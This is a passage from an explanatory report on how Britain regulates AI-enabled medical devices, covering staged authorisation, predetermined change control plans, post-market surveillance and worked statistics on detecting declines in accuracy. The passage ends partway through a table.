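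The harm from narrow rules is harder to see because it is spread over many patients. A note-taking tool that makes a serious error in one note out of a thousand would make 100 serious errors a day if doctors used it for 100,000 daily consultations, and each might look like an ordinary slip by a busy doctor. Anne Kinderlerer, who leads on digital health for the Royal College of Physicians, argues that light regulation now risks a "much larger correction" later, if failures destroy confidence and ministers respond with tighter restrictions. Such a correction would hurt small firms too.

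The two sides disagree less than it seems, because how broadly to define a medical device is a separate choice from what duties to impose. Parliament could bring more products under some form of oversight while imposing only light duties on most of them. Workshop participants favoured a scheme like this for all products used in healthcare, whether or not they are medical devices. It would let a regulator see each product's purpose without requiring a full quality management system. Participants also suggested that makers of borderline products publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why their product isn't a device. The MHRA could not enforce this under current law, so the companies most in need of scrutiny could decline to publish one.

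A light scheme would therefore need legal force, and someone would have to check at least a sample of what companies declare. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with Class I across more products.

### What the government has promised, and what it has drafted

The MHRA has promised to consult in 2027 on how to qualify and classify AI-enabled devices, in response to the Commission's first recommendation. It has not committed to a particular definition or said which products would move up a class. For now, a company that could self-declare its product before October can still do so.

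The MHRA's draft regulations, published in May 2026, complicate this promise. They contain more detailed classification rules for devices overall, but software would generally stay in Class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The EU currently puts such software in Class IIa under a dedicated rule. The British draft appears to have no equivalent rule and covers software under active devices, according to LexBlog's *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (2026).

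The draft would ban misleading or unsupported claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance, including in sales material. This would help with note-taking tools and wellness apps, but it would do less about products whose makers avoid medical claims altogether, since the ban covers only devices.

In May, Latham & Watkins expected the government to adopt the draft in December 2026 and bring it into force in June 2027, if Parliament approved. On that timetable, Britain would confirm Class I as the usual class for medical software in the same year that the MHRA consults on whether to change that. The maker of a therapy chatbot could then declare for itself that the product complies with the new regulations while the MHRA was still consulting on whether to require an outside check.

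## Allowing early use under supervision before full authorisation

The maker of a product in the higher-risk Class IIa must normally satisfy an approved body before any hospital can use the product in ordinary care, but some of the most useful evidence comes only from that use. Controlled testing alone does not sufficiently reproduce real-world performance, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The Commission therefore proposes staged authorisation, in which hospitals would first use a new product under supervision and within limits, and its maker would get wider permission once the results supported it.

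The MHRA compared supervised early use to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, had argued for something similar while the Commission was still at work. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, he said AI devices need a "more proportionate barrier" to entry, followed by much more sophisticated monitoring in real use.

Although the government "accepted in full" all 44 recommendations, it committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation pathways, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Companies cannot currently apply for staged authorisation, and a roadmap with timelines for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

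### From the first patient to full authorisation

The table sets out the pathway as the MHRA's press release and HTN describe it. The questions in the last column remain open because the government is only exploring the idea.

| Step | What the Commission proposed | Still to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | New AI models | What counts as new, and how much evidence a company needs before the first patient |
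| Host | Healthcare providers that can show AI readiness | The test of readiness, and who applies it |
| Limits | Close supervision, tight guardrails and extra risk controls | Who supervises, how many patients are involved, and whether a clinician checks every result |
| Evidence | Data on safety and performance in real use | What to measure, for how long and against what standard |
| Decision | Fuller authorisation for products that prove themselves | Who decides, by when, and what happens to a product that fails |

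The entry rules would determine whether companies use the pathway. Companies that can self-declare in Class I, or that hold a CE mark, have little reason to accept supervision. The pathway would therefore mainly attract higher-class products that don't yet have a certificate, unless the MHRA made it compulsory for others. If it stays voluntary, companies with weak evidence have the most to gain from it, so lenient entry requirements would be dangerous.

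Approved bodies currently certify Class IIa products, but the Commission wants the MHRA to introduce the staged authorisations, so the agency may grant the first permission itself. If an approved body still made the final decision, it would have to judge evidence from a trial period it had no part in designing, and could ask for more. A company would want both organisations to agree on the evidence required before the first hospital starts using the product.

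The MHRA's phrase "fuller authorisation" leaves room for more than two stages. A tool that behaves differently from place to place probably needs several tests. The Leeds stroke tool, for example, might start in three hospitals, with a radiologist reading every scan immediately whether or not the software raises an alert. It could then move to 20 hospitals, including some with older scanners, before going on general sale.

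Staged authorisation would also put many more products close to the line between research and ordinary care, which the Health Research Authority asked the Commission to clarify. If early use counts as research, a hospital will usually have to ask patients for their consent, which it may not have to do for ordinary care.

### Trusting the company or trusting the hospital

In February 2026 the commissioners considered "earned autonomy", one of two grounds they discussed for letting a product in early. Under it, a developer with a strong record of responsible practice would go through a more streamlined process before sale. The MHRA's minutes show that members thought this would depend on how well the company monitors its products after sale, and on its culture and digital capability. They wanted a clear statement of the problem the scheme would solve, including the risks it would avoid.

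Earned autonomy would favour established companies, since a start-up has no track record. A good record is also weak evidence about a new product, because a firm that has run an excellent X-ray tool for years may still build a poor chatbot.

In March the commissioners considered one paper that proposed accrediting providers with a high level of AI readiness so that they could offer patients earlier access to AI, and another that set out a pathway for using earlier-stage systems. According to the MHRA's minutes, the accreditation scheme would have tiers, and members wanted incentives for providers to move up them. They agreed that someone first had to define "AI readiness" and "novel", and that manufacturers must not have lighter duties to show that their products are safe, perform well and improve patient outcomes.

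Members also suggested faster ways to settle disputes, so that long court cases don't interrupt early access. It is unclear from the minutes whose disputes these would be. A quick ruling makes sense if a company and a regulator disagree about whether the evidence meets the agreed standard, but it would be much harder to defend for an injured patient's claim, because the patient may need time to find out what the software did.

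Denniston stressed at both meetings that the proposals were meant to stimulate discussion and were "not under active development". Less than six months later, the Commission recommended a pathway built on AI-ready hospitals. That is the better of the two choices, because a hospital can watch a product closely and stop using it the same day. But the hospitals that qualify first will tend to have good data systems and enough staff, so their results will be a poor guide to how a product would perform in a coastal hospital with an old scanner.

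### What early approval of medicines has shown

The MHRA already has a small precedent for devices. Under a pilot, the Innovative Devices Access Pathway, it could grant controlled access to a technology that addressed an unmet clinical need but had not been through a full conformity assessment. The pilot's partners were still evaluating it in August 2025, when the MHRA (2025) wrote that it had published plans for a further early access service. "Promising" is a looser test than unmet need, and an AI tool that reads scans slightly faster than its rivals might pass it.

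Early approval has a much longer record in medicines. Under conditional approval, a company may sell a drug on incomplete evidence, usually because patients lack a good alternative, but must finish the studies afterwards. The MHRA runs such a scheme, and each authorisation lasts one year unless the agency renews it.

In 2017 the European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of the EU's scheme for conditionally authorising medicines. It had granted 30 conditional authorisations by mid-2016, and 11 had become full authorisations, after about four years on average. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and the other 17, some of which were quite recent, were still conditional. The agency had not revoked or suspended any, perhaps because it had chosen its drugs well or because it found it hard to take a drug away from patients already using it.

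The American record is less reassuring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants "accelerated approval" on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and usually requires a confirmatory trial. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those had missed a planned completion date. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of the 46.

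Most of the studies are finished, but many finish late, and full approval doesn't always mean patients benefited. In December 2022 Congress responded by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. A similar rule for staged authorisation could require the company and its host hospitals to agree on the study and start collecting comparison data before the software affects any patient's care.

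AI tools can be quicker to evaluate than drugs. A cancer trial may need years to show whether patients live longer, whereas doctors usually know within days whether a patient had a stroke. A company with a good tool and three busy hospitals could have a useful answer in months, so a provisional permission that lasts six years would be hard to justify.

### NICE's early value assessments

In 2022 NICE began early value assessments, which deal with a later decision than the MHRA's. The product normally has regulatory approval already, and NICE considers whether the NHS should use it while evidence on its benefits and costs is still limited. If NICE recommends it, NICE also lists the evidence that the company and hospitals should collect in the meantime.

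In one of these assessments, in January 2025, NICE said that while more evidence was gathered, urgent care services could use four AI products that help staff spot fractures on X-rays. In another, in September 2023, it declined to recommend AI software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer in patients referred by GPs, and asked for more research first.

The two schemes could work well together if the MHRA and NICE agreed on one set of data. Otherwise, a company might spend a year proving to the MHRA that its stroke tool is accurate and then start again for NICE, which would also want to know whether faster alerts led to faster treatment and what that cost.

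### The risk to the first patients

The simplest objection is that patients would carry the risk before anyone has shown that the product works. Denniston and Hughes give this some support in the foreword to the Commission's own report, where they write that the system should keep out technologies that are unsafe, ineffective or "not yet ready".

A product that enters at the first stage is almost by definition not quite ready. Accuracy was the top priority for the 78 members of the public in the Health Foundation's workshops on AI regulation.

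Jennifer Dixon, the commissioner who runs the Health Foundation, offers part of a reply in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* (Dixon, 2026), noting that current access to care is "neither perfectly equitable nor perfectly safe". If a hospital has no stroke specialist at night, patients there already face a risk that a decent tool might reduce. This argument supports tools that fill a gap, but gives little support to a tool that would replace something the hospital already does well.

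Supporters can also say that a certified product may now go to every hospital at once, with no supervised period. Whether staged authorisation would be safer depends on whether the supervised stage adds to the evidence companies must produce before sale or replaces some of it. The commissioners had favoured letting companies produce some of that evidence after sale, and the promise of earlier access makes little sense otherwise. The first patients would then take on some extra risk to reduce the risk for later patients.

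A small first stage can also miss rare errors. If an event has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose three hospitals use the stroke tool on 3,000 patients without a serious error. The true rate could still be one in 1,000. If 300 of those patients came from one ethnic group, the rate for that group could be as high as one in 100. A first stage without serious errors would justify moving to more hospitals, but not ending supervision.

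### When doctors defer to the tool

Supervision usually means that a clinician checks the output, so the reliance bias that worried participants in the MHRA's workshop matters here too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. These drops are large enough to take seriously, although this was an experiment and no patient's care depended on it.

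ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, describes the same danger in hospitals. A person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped or settled. Under staged authorisation this would also spoil the evidence. If doctors tend to go along with the stroke tool, the records will show high agreement between doctor and software, and the company could present that agreement as accuracy.

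One practical remedy is a silent run before launch, which exposes no patient to the tool's mistakes but doesn't show how doctors will react to the alerts. Once the tool is live, doctors can record their own reading before they see the software's, and independent reviewers can check a random sample of cases. Accurx, which sells a note-taking tool, says it already reviews a random sample of notes every month, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

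Each of these takes staff time, and recording a separate reading first would reduce the speed that a stroke tool is supposed to provide. A hospital could reasonably record separate readings for a sample of scans. It should not be able to meet the supervision requirement just by stating that a doctor remains in charge.

### Stopping once a hospital depends on it

Withdrawing a product is easy in the first week but much harder after two years, when the hospital may have changed its night rota, new doctors may never have worked without the alerts, and managers may have spent the savings. NICE faced a version of this problem with the chest X-ray software in 2023. It did not recommend the software for general use, but it let centres already using it continue if they evaluated it and a clinician also reviewed the images.

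The best safeguard is a permission that ends on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it, as with the MHRA's conditional authorisations for medicines. The company then has to make the case for continuing, and officials don't have to prove that the product is dangerous. Hospitals would also need to keep their old way of working in place during the supervised stage, with enough staff to return to it. That makes early use more expensive, so hospitals mainly interested in saving money might not want to take part.

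An expiry date can still do harm if a tool works well but its paperwork is late. The regulator could briefly extend use at existing sites while barring new ones, which would keep the service running without rewarding the company for the delay.

### Whether the NHS can produce the evidence

Even a well-designed pathway depends on measuring the results properly. Dixon writes that formal research in the NHS is generally done well, though not always quickly or cheaply. Local evaluations, which hospitals run to see how a new service is going, are of "very mixed quality". Many are weak, and she says there are often strong incentives to overstate the results.

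Staged authorisation would strengthen those incentives. The company needs good results to get fuller authorisation. The hospital may want to keep its early access, and the doctor who championed the tool may want to publish a success. A before-and-after comparison could easily make the tool look better than it is, which would suit all of them. If the stroke tool arrived in the same month as two new specialists, treatment times would improve even if the software had no effect.

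Dixon proposes strengthening, standardising and formalising this kind of evaluation. For staged authorisation, that could mean one national protocol for each type of product, with outcomes fixed in advance and analysts employed by neither the company nor the hospital. Results from three hospitals could then be pooled, which is rarely possible with three separate local reports. The organisation that pays for the work should not be able to choose the analysts.

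A full research trial for every product would be more reliable still, but it could take so long that early access lost its purpose. AI products, unlike drugs, may also change during a trial. If the Leeds company retrained its model halfway through, the 3,000 patients would be split between two versions of the tool, and the regulator would have to decide how far the first version's results apply to the second.

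## Approving changes to an AI device in advance

The Leeds company will also want to retrain its stroke tool once it has a certificate. If the retraining counts as a "significant change", the company may need a new assessment before hospitals can use the updated version. Regulators hope to avoid some of these repeat assessments with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A manufacturer writes down which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, an outside body approves the plan, and the manufacturer can then release any update that follows it.

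### Why a company might leave a worsening model alone

Suppose a hospital replaces its CT scanners and the stroke tool starts missing more strokes on the new images. The company could perhaps retrain the model in a few weeks, but a new assessment would add cost and delay. If accuracy falls slowly and no one reports serious harm, leaving the old version running is the cheapest option.

According to HTN, the Commission wrote that AI models need regular upkeep to stay safe and that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily". The Commission wants the MHRA to provide a clear way to authorise changes before companies make them.

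It is also hard to tell which changes are significant. Engineers who change the metal in a hip implant can usually predict the effect on its strength. But a company that retrains a model alters a very large number of internal values at once, and finds out the effect by testing. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, a report on a February 2026 workshop, Great Britain has no formal guidance on significant changes to AI devices, and even limited changes may trigger reassessment, which could slow improvements.

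### What goes into a plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is for changes that would otherwise need authorisation and that keep the device within its original intended purpose, according to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026), where regulators from different countries agree on common approaches. The plan lists the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. For example, a manufacturer might write a PCCP for a hypothetical tool that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check.

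The list of changes has to be narrow enough to test. An entry such as "improve the model" would allow almost anything. With "retrain the existing model on new X-rays from adults, up to four times a year", the approved body knows what to expect, and the plan can't be used to extend the tool to children.

In the protocol, the company explains where the new X-rays will come from, how doctors will confirm which patients had cancer, and how it will keep its test images out of training. Keeping them out matters a great deal because a model can score very well on images it has learned from. The diagnoses should come from biopsies or later scans. If they came from radiologists who had seen the tool's results, the tool would partly be learning from its own output.

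The protocol also sets the pass marks, and the company must commit to them before it sees any results. The pass marks need to cover more than one kind of error. A tool that flagged every X-ray would find every cancer, so a plan that sets a minimum for cancers found also needs a maximum for false alarms.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. For example, a new version might find more cancers but send twice as many healthy people for CT scans, which some hospitals couldn't cope with. Changes to the display can matter as much as changes to the model. Participants in the MHRA's workshop gave the example of a shifted decimal point.

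The plan should also cover the release of an update and the period afterwards. The company might send the update to three hospitals first and return them to the previous version (a rollback) if missed cancers rise above a set level. To do this, it has to keep the old version ready to run. Workshop participants warned that going back to working without AI may be unrealistic, because staffing and routines adapt to the software.

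Users need to know about some updates too. A radiologist who has learned to trust the tool to find small tumours near the heart should be told if the new version is worse at finding them. Participants wanted the MHRA to say which changes companies should always notify users about, particularly those that affect the tool's outputs or how doctors interpret them, and which changes companies could publicise less actively.

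### Two updates to a chest X-ray tool

Under the invented plan, the tool's sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers it finds, must be at least 92% overall. Its sensitivity for each age group may be no more than two percentage points below that of the version the approved body assessed. The company tests each version on the same 1,000 X-rays, all from patients who turned out to have lung cancer. It runs a separate test on healthy patients to check that false alarms stay within their limit.

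| Patients in the test | Approved version | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 (200) | 93.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| 60 to 74 (500) | 94.0% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| 75 and over (300) | 92.0% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 93.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Result | – | Pass | Fail |

The first update passes. Sensitivity falls by one point among the oldest patients, which the plan allows, so the company can release the update without seeking further approval.

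The second update has the best overall score but fails. It misses 32 cancers among the 300 oldest patients, compared with 24 for the approved version, so its detection rate in that group is 2.7 points lower. The company has to keep the first update in use while it finds out why. Perhaps most of the new training images came from younger people. The company can retrain the model and test it again, or apply for separate approval if it thinks the gain for younger patients justifies the loss for older ones.

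This result depended on the choice of baseline. Among the oldest patients, the second update lost only 1.7 points compared with the first, so it would have passed if the first update had been the baseline. If each update only had to stay within two points of the one before, a group could lose ten points over five updates without any update failing.

Chance also affects the result. The two-point limit equals six X-rays among 300 patients, and the second update exceeded it by two X-rays. With a true sensitivity of 92%, a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about three points either way. Comparing both versions on the same images reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. To measure sensitivity in the oldest group to within one point, the company would need X-rays from about 2,800 patients in that group who have cancer. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026)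 concludes that pass marks should be both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. A small company may struggle to meet both conditions for a group with few patients.

A company that fails could also keep retraining and testing on the same 1,000 images until one version passes by chance. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require a second set of images that the company hasn't used.

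All of this depends on someone being able to check the company's results. In March 2026, an MHRA official presented these plans to the commissioners, who asked what performance data regulators would be able to see. The MHRA's minutes don't record an answer. If the approved body sees only the plan but not the test results, the company judges its own results, although it can't change the pass mark afterwards.

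### What the February workshop found

The AI Airlock and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, co-hosted a workshop on change plans and surveillance on 11 February 2026. Participants included people from the MHRA, NICE, the NHS, industry and universities. They discussed a draft MHRA flowchart for identifying significant changes and considered how change plans might work for three real products. NHS England's Safe Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise patient records. DeepX AI's Dermosight helps to assess suspected skin cancers in pharmacies. Eye2Gene, which is still a research tool, combines retinal scans with genetic data to help identify inherited eye disease.

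The flowchart covers, in order, whether a change alters the intended purpose, the change itself, and its impact. Participants agreed on the clearest cases, saying that extending a product from adults to children would probably be significant and that any change that raised the risk class should fall outside a plan.

They disagreed about products with a very broad purpose, such as one for "all patients". The maker could start using such a product on a group it had barely tested, whose risks might be quite different, without changing the stated purpose. If the MHRA allowed this under a plan, companies would have a good reason to write broad purposes from the start.

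They also disagreed about how closely regulators should be involved. Some wanted regulators to oversee most changes, while others thought a lighter process could handle even significant ones. They discussed targeted reviews as one option. This seems sensible for cases like the failed X-ray update, because an approved body could examine the results for patients over 75 without reassessing the whole product.

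DeepX's case showed how a plan might help correct unequal performance. UK datasets contain too few images of darker skin, and a tool trained on them may do worse for those patients without this showing in its average score. The company wanted a plan, agreed in advance, for retraining the model as better data became available. But training a model to work reliably for every group may take roughly ten times as much data as the UK has, so DeepX might have to use foreign or synthetic images. It is not yet clear whether regulators would accept them, and participants warned that synthetic images can amplify bias. The alternative is to restrict the tool to the groups it works well for, which is safer but leaves other patients without it.

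For Eye2Gene, the difficulty was the test itself. Scientists keep linking new genes to eye disease, so a fixed set of test cases gradually stops representing what the tool does. Updating the cases fixes this but also changes the standard the approved body agreed to. With rare diseases, there may be too few patients to build a new test quickly.

Participants strongly agreed that many small changes can add up to a significant one, but not on when a product becomes new. They also thought a plan should include only changes the company can monitor properly. Surveillance could then trigger a planned update when accuracy fell below a set level, or stop one if it raised a safety concern. Companies detect such a fall through their monitoring systems, and the plans are not generally meant for responding to device failures.

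The MHRA says the workshop's findings are not its policy. Its report also doesn't give the number of people who held each view, so it is more useful as a list of problems than as evidence of what the sector wants.

### American practice and the shared principles

Companies in the United States can already use these plans. In 2020 the FDA authorised software from Caption Health that guides users through a heart ultrasound, based on an application that included a plan for future changes. Congress explicitly authorised the practice in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. A company with an authorised plan doesn't need to file a new application for changes that follow the plan.

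The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The agency reviews the plan as part of the application for the device, and expects it to include a description of the changes, a protocol and an impact assessment. The company should also explain whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A company could therefore propose to adapt its tool to the patients and scanners at each site, which might help the coastal hospital with the older scanner but would mean testing many versions instead of one.

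The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* sets out five guiding principles shared by the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA. The three regulators published them in October 2023, according to Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, which stresses that they are not law. Under the principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes within the device's original purpose. It should be based on risk, including the combined risk of several changes, and on evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company should be open with users about the plan and manage it over the product's whole life.

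The principles would rule out a vague plan but don't specify how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable. The IMDRF document, finalised in August 2026 after consultation on a draft, gives regulators a more recent common basis for writing their own rules.

### Changes that a plan can't cover

No maker of chest X-ray software could have listed COVID-19 among its planned changes in 2019. When an unexpected event requires a change outside the plan, the company needs a new assessment or an amended plan. Workshop participants discussed letting approved bodies re-approve a plan after the device is on sale. Companies may try to avoid this by writing very broad plans, but the approved body would then be approving changes it can't foresee. A quick way to amend narrow plans would be safer.

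It is also unclear when ordinary maintenance, such as a bug fix or security update, becomes a significant change, and participants wanted the MHRA to explain this. A company that has just discovered a security hole should not have to wait to find out whether its fix is significant.

Models that learn continuously are even harder to approve in advance. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) separates static models, which don't update once on the market, from those that retrain in batches or continuously. The X-ray company retrains in batches, so it can test each version before release. If a model learns from every patient, the version hospitals are using will have changed slightly by the time test results come back. Workshop participants worried that these updates might count as a constant series of significant changes.

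One solution is to let a copy of the model learn in the background and release a snapshot only after it has passed the tests. This amounts to retraining in batches, but the company would lose little, because few diseases change so fast that a tool has to adapt overnight. The commissioners also discussed building monitoring into future AI systems that can produce other AI systems.

### Products built on another company's model

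Many newer products, such as NHS England's summarising tool, run on a general-purpose language model that another company built and continues to update. The tool's developers can change the model, its instructions (prompts), the documents it receives or its settings, and a change to one can affect how the others work.

Workshop participants thought a plan could probably cover small changes to prompts, if the company documented them and the results stayed within agreed limits. They thought switching to a different version of the underlying model was riskier and would fall outside a plan in most cases. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how NHS England used synthetic data to test a plan for the summarising tool, including whether a plan could cover an upgrade from version 3.7 to 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude. The team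 concluded that plans and surveillance work well together for expected maintenance, as long as the company has a robust way to compare performance before and after a change. This result from a test environment is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether changing the model should count as maintenance.

The supplier decides when to retire an old model, so if every replacement needs a fresh assessment, a device maker could lose the approved model before the new one is approved. The maker could ask the supplier for a long notice period, or use a model it can download and run itself. Participants also worried about changes to underlying models that device makers can't clearly see. A plan is of little use for changes the maker doesn't know about.

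There is a reasonable case for letting plans cover some replacements, since retraining an X-ray model can also change all of its internal values and regulators are willing to judge the result by testing. But summaries are harder to test. An X-ray tool either flags a cancer or doesn't, while a summary can invent a fact, leave out an allergy or emphasise the wrong problem, and the same record may produce a different summary the next time. The company would have to test each record several times and count several kinds of error. It could use a second AI system to grade the summaries, though participants pointed out that this system might miss the same errors as the first. Until these tests improve, an outside body should look at a new underlying model before it writes summaries that doctors rely on.

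That safeguard would apply only to medical devices. Under the MHRA's July guidance, many summarising tools fall outside device law, so their makers can replace the underlying model without asking a device regulator.

### The British rules still to come

The MHRA supports the use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but the 2002 Regulations do not formally provide for them. The draft regulations of May 2026 would do so. According to Latham & Watkins, an approved body would have to approve the plan, and the manufacturer would have to include it in the technical documentation before making any of the planned changes.

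In the US the FDA reviews every plan, but in Britain several approved bodies would do so, and some might be stricter than others. The plans would also do little for some companies. A company that self-declares a Class I product has no reassessment to avoid, because no approved body assesses the product in the first place. A company that relies on a CE mark would still have to satisfy its EU notified body about changes, even if a British approved body accepted them.

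The government promised that the MHRA would issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI-enabled devices by December 2026, as the MHRA announced in October. The agency does not appear to have published it by 5 December. The Airlock's Phase 2 report had recommended guidance on what a plan should contain, which changes it can include and when a change to an AI device is significant. Workshop participants also asked for templates, worked examples, advice on test data, and rules that match other countries' rules.

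Generative AI may need separate treatment. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to the technology at a conference in Boston in October 2026. The X-ray company would benefit most from more basic guidance on which version to compare an update with, how many patients to test in each group, and whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

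## Monitoring devices in use, reporting harm and enforcing the rules

A change plan helps patients only if the company notices that its product has got worse. The Commission therefore wants AI-enabled medical devices to undergo what the MHRA in September called "continuous, real-world monitoring" throughout their working life, so that regulators rely less on a single approval.

More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade later had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The recalled devices shared no consistent features, so a regulator could not easily have identified them beforehand. Most medical AI interprets data or gives advice rather than treating patients, so its recall rate may be quite different, but its failures are probably also hard to predict.

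### What the law already requires

Great Britain brought in new surveillance rules on 16 June 2025, through an amendment to the 2002 Regulations. They apply to devices with a UKCA or CE mark. A manufacturer must run a surveillance system throughout the device's lifetime and follow a written plan. The plan covers the company's data sources, such as complaints, user feedback and published studies, and the indicators and thresholds that would make it reconsider whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

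A manufacturer's safety reporting depends on the device's risk class. For Class I devices, it writes a fairly simple surveillance report. For higher classes, it writes a fuller periodic safety update report, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for Classes IIb and III. The MHRA can ask to see these reports but doesn't routinely receive all of them.

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. An incident counts even if the device caused the harm only indirectly, as most software would. If the Leeds stroke tool fails to flag a scan and a doctor therefore treats the patient too late, the company must still report it, even though the doctor made the decision.

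Companies must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This rule comes closest to covering performance drift, a change in accuracy over time or between places. But it works only if someone has recorded the individual errors as incidents.

The weakness of these rules is that manufacturers have a lot of freedom over what to measure. The Leeds company could write a plan that relies mostly on complaints from hospitals, and might never check the scans its tool passed as clear.

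### What the Commission would add

Most of the Commission's proposals would make existing duties more specific or make the results available to more people. Coates (2026) reported in *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* that early warnings about devices could reach healthcare providers and the public faster, and that the MHRA could fine manufacturers that break the law and put patients at risk. The table combines that report with HTN's account of the recommendations and the MHRA's September announcement.

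| Subject | In force now | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The company chooses its indicators and reports every year or two if the device is above Class I | More regular performance reports on AI-enabled devices |
| Gradual decline | The company reports serious incidents and significant trends | A process for reporting degradation and emerging risks |
| Early warnings | The company tells the MHRA and its customers when it takes safety action | Faster sharing with healthcare providers and the public |
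| Reports from staff and patients | The Yellow Card scheme | A better Yellow Card scheme |
| Public information | A register of devices and published safety notices | Searchable safety information on each AI-enabled device |
| Penalties | Enforcement notices, prosecution and a little-known power to fine | Financial penalties and stronger enforcement |

The process for reporting degradation could make the most difference. A company that sees accuracy falling but can't identify a patient who was harmed has no obvious incident to report. It may also fear that telling the regulator will drive customers away. A separate process would let it report the decline early, when a new setting or an update under an approved change plan may be enough to fix it.

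### What a company would have to measure

Sensitivity is the most useful measure for the stroke tool, as it is for the chest X-ray tool. The company would also want to know how many of its alerts are false and how long alerts take to reach a doctor. It should break these figures down by hospital, scanner and patient group.

To calculate sensitivity, the company needs the correct answer for each patient. For a stroke, this is usually the specialist's final diagnosis, which is ready within days and is often based on a second scan. The diagnosis is in the hospital's records, and the software's output may be in another system. Someone has to link them, with permission to share the data, before anyone can count the errors.

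The time it takes to find out whether a product worked varies widely. A radiologist's report may settle within a day whether a patient had a fracture, but confirming or ruling out lung cancer may take months of follow-up scans. For a therapy chatbot, there may never be a clear answer, because a user who stops replying may have recovered, given up or become more ill.

False alarms are also much easier to find than missed cases, because a doctor looks at each scan the tool flags and soon learns whether the alert was right. If the tool doesn't flag a scan and the doctor trusts that result, nobody may look again. A company that checks only its alerts could report excellent results while the tool misses more and more strokes. Specialists can detect this problem by re-reading a random sample of the scans that the tool passed as clear.

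Next, the company needs a threshold for action, set in advance like the pass marks in a change plan. A small fall in performance might lead the company to check a larger sample, and a big one to warn every hospital. Hospital staff are often the right people to act first, because the cause may be a new scanner or a changed setting. If they find no local cause, the company should check whether other hospitals have the same problem. The MHRA needs to be involved if patients are at risk or the company is slow to act.

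### A screening example

An important decline in performance can be hard to detect, as breast screening shows. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

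Suppose a British hospital adopts a similar system and its sensitivity falls from 80.5% to 75%, perhaps after a change to the mammography machines. All the figures in this example except the 80.5% are illustrative. If the hospital screens 20,000 women a year and seven in every 1,000 have cancer, it would miss 35 of the 140 cancers each year instead of about 27.

Eight more missed cancers in a year could easily be chance. A statistician would want a test that rarely raises a false alarm but usually detects a real fall. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power), the number of cancers needed is roughly

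n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity, 0.805, and p₁ is the new one, 0.75. The answer is about 340 cancers, or 49,000 screens. Among 340 cancers, the hospital would expect to miss 66 at the old rate and 85 at the new one, and the test would raise the alarm at 79.

This hospital needs nearly two and a half years to screen 49,000 women. By then it will have missed about 19 cancers that it would have found at the old rate. If it ran the test after one year, its chance of noticing the drop would be slightly under half.

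The real delay is longer, because measuring sensitivity depends on cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next invitation. The NHS invites women every three years, so the last missed cancers may take three more years to appear. Even if the company collected data continuously, it could still wait more than five years for a full answer.

Hospitals can shorten the first part of the wait by pooling their results. The table compares the hospital on its own with a group of ten hospitals of the same size.

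| Who monitors | Fall in the combined figure | Cancers needed | Time to screen enough women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, which is affected | 5.5 points | 340 | About 2 years 5 months |
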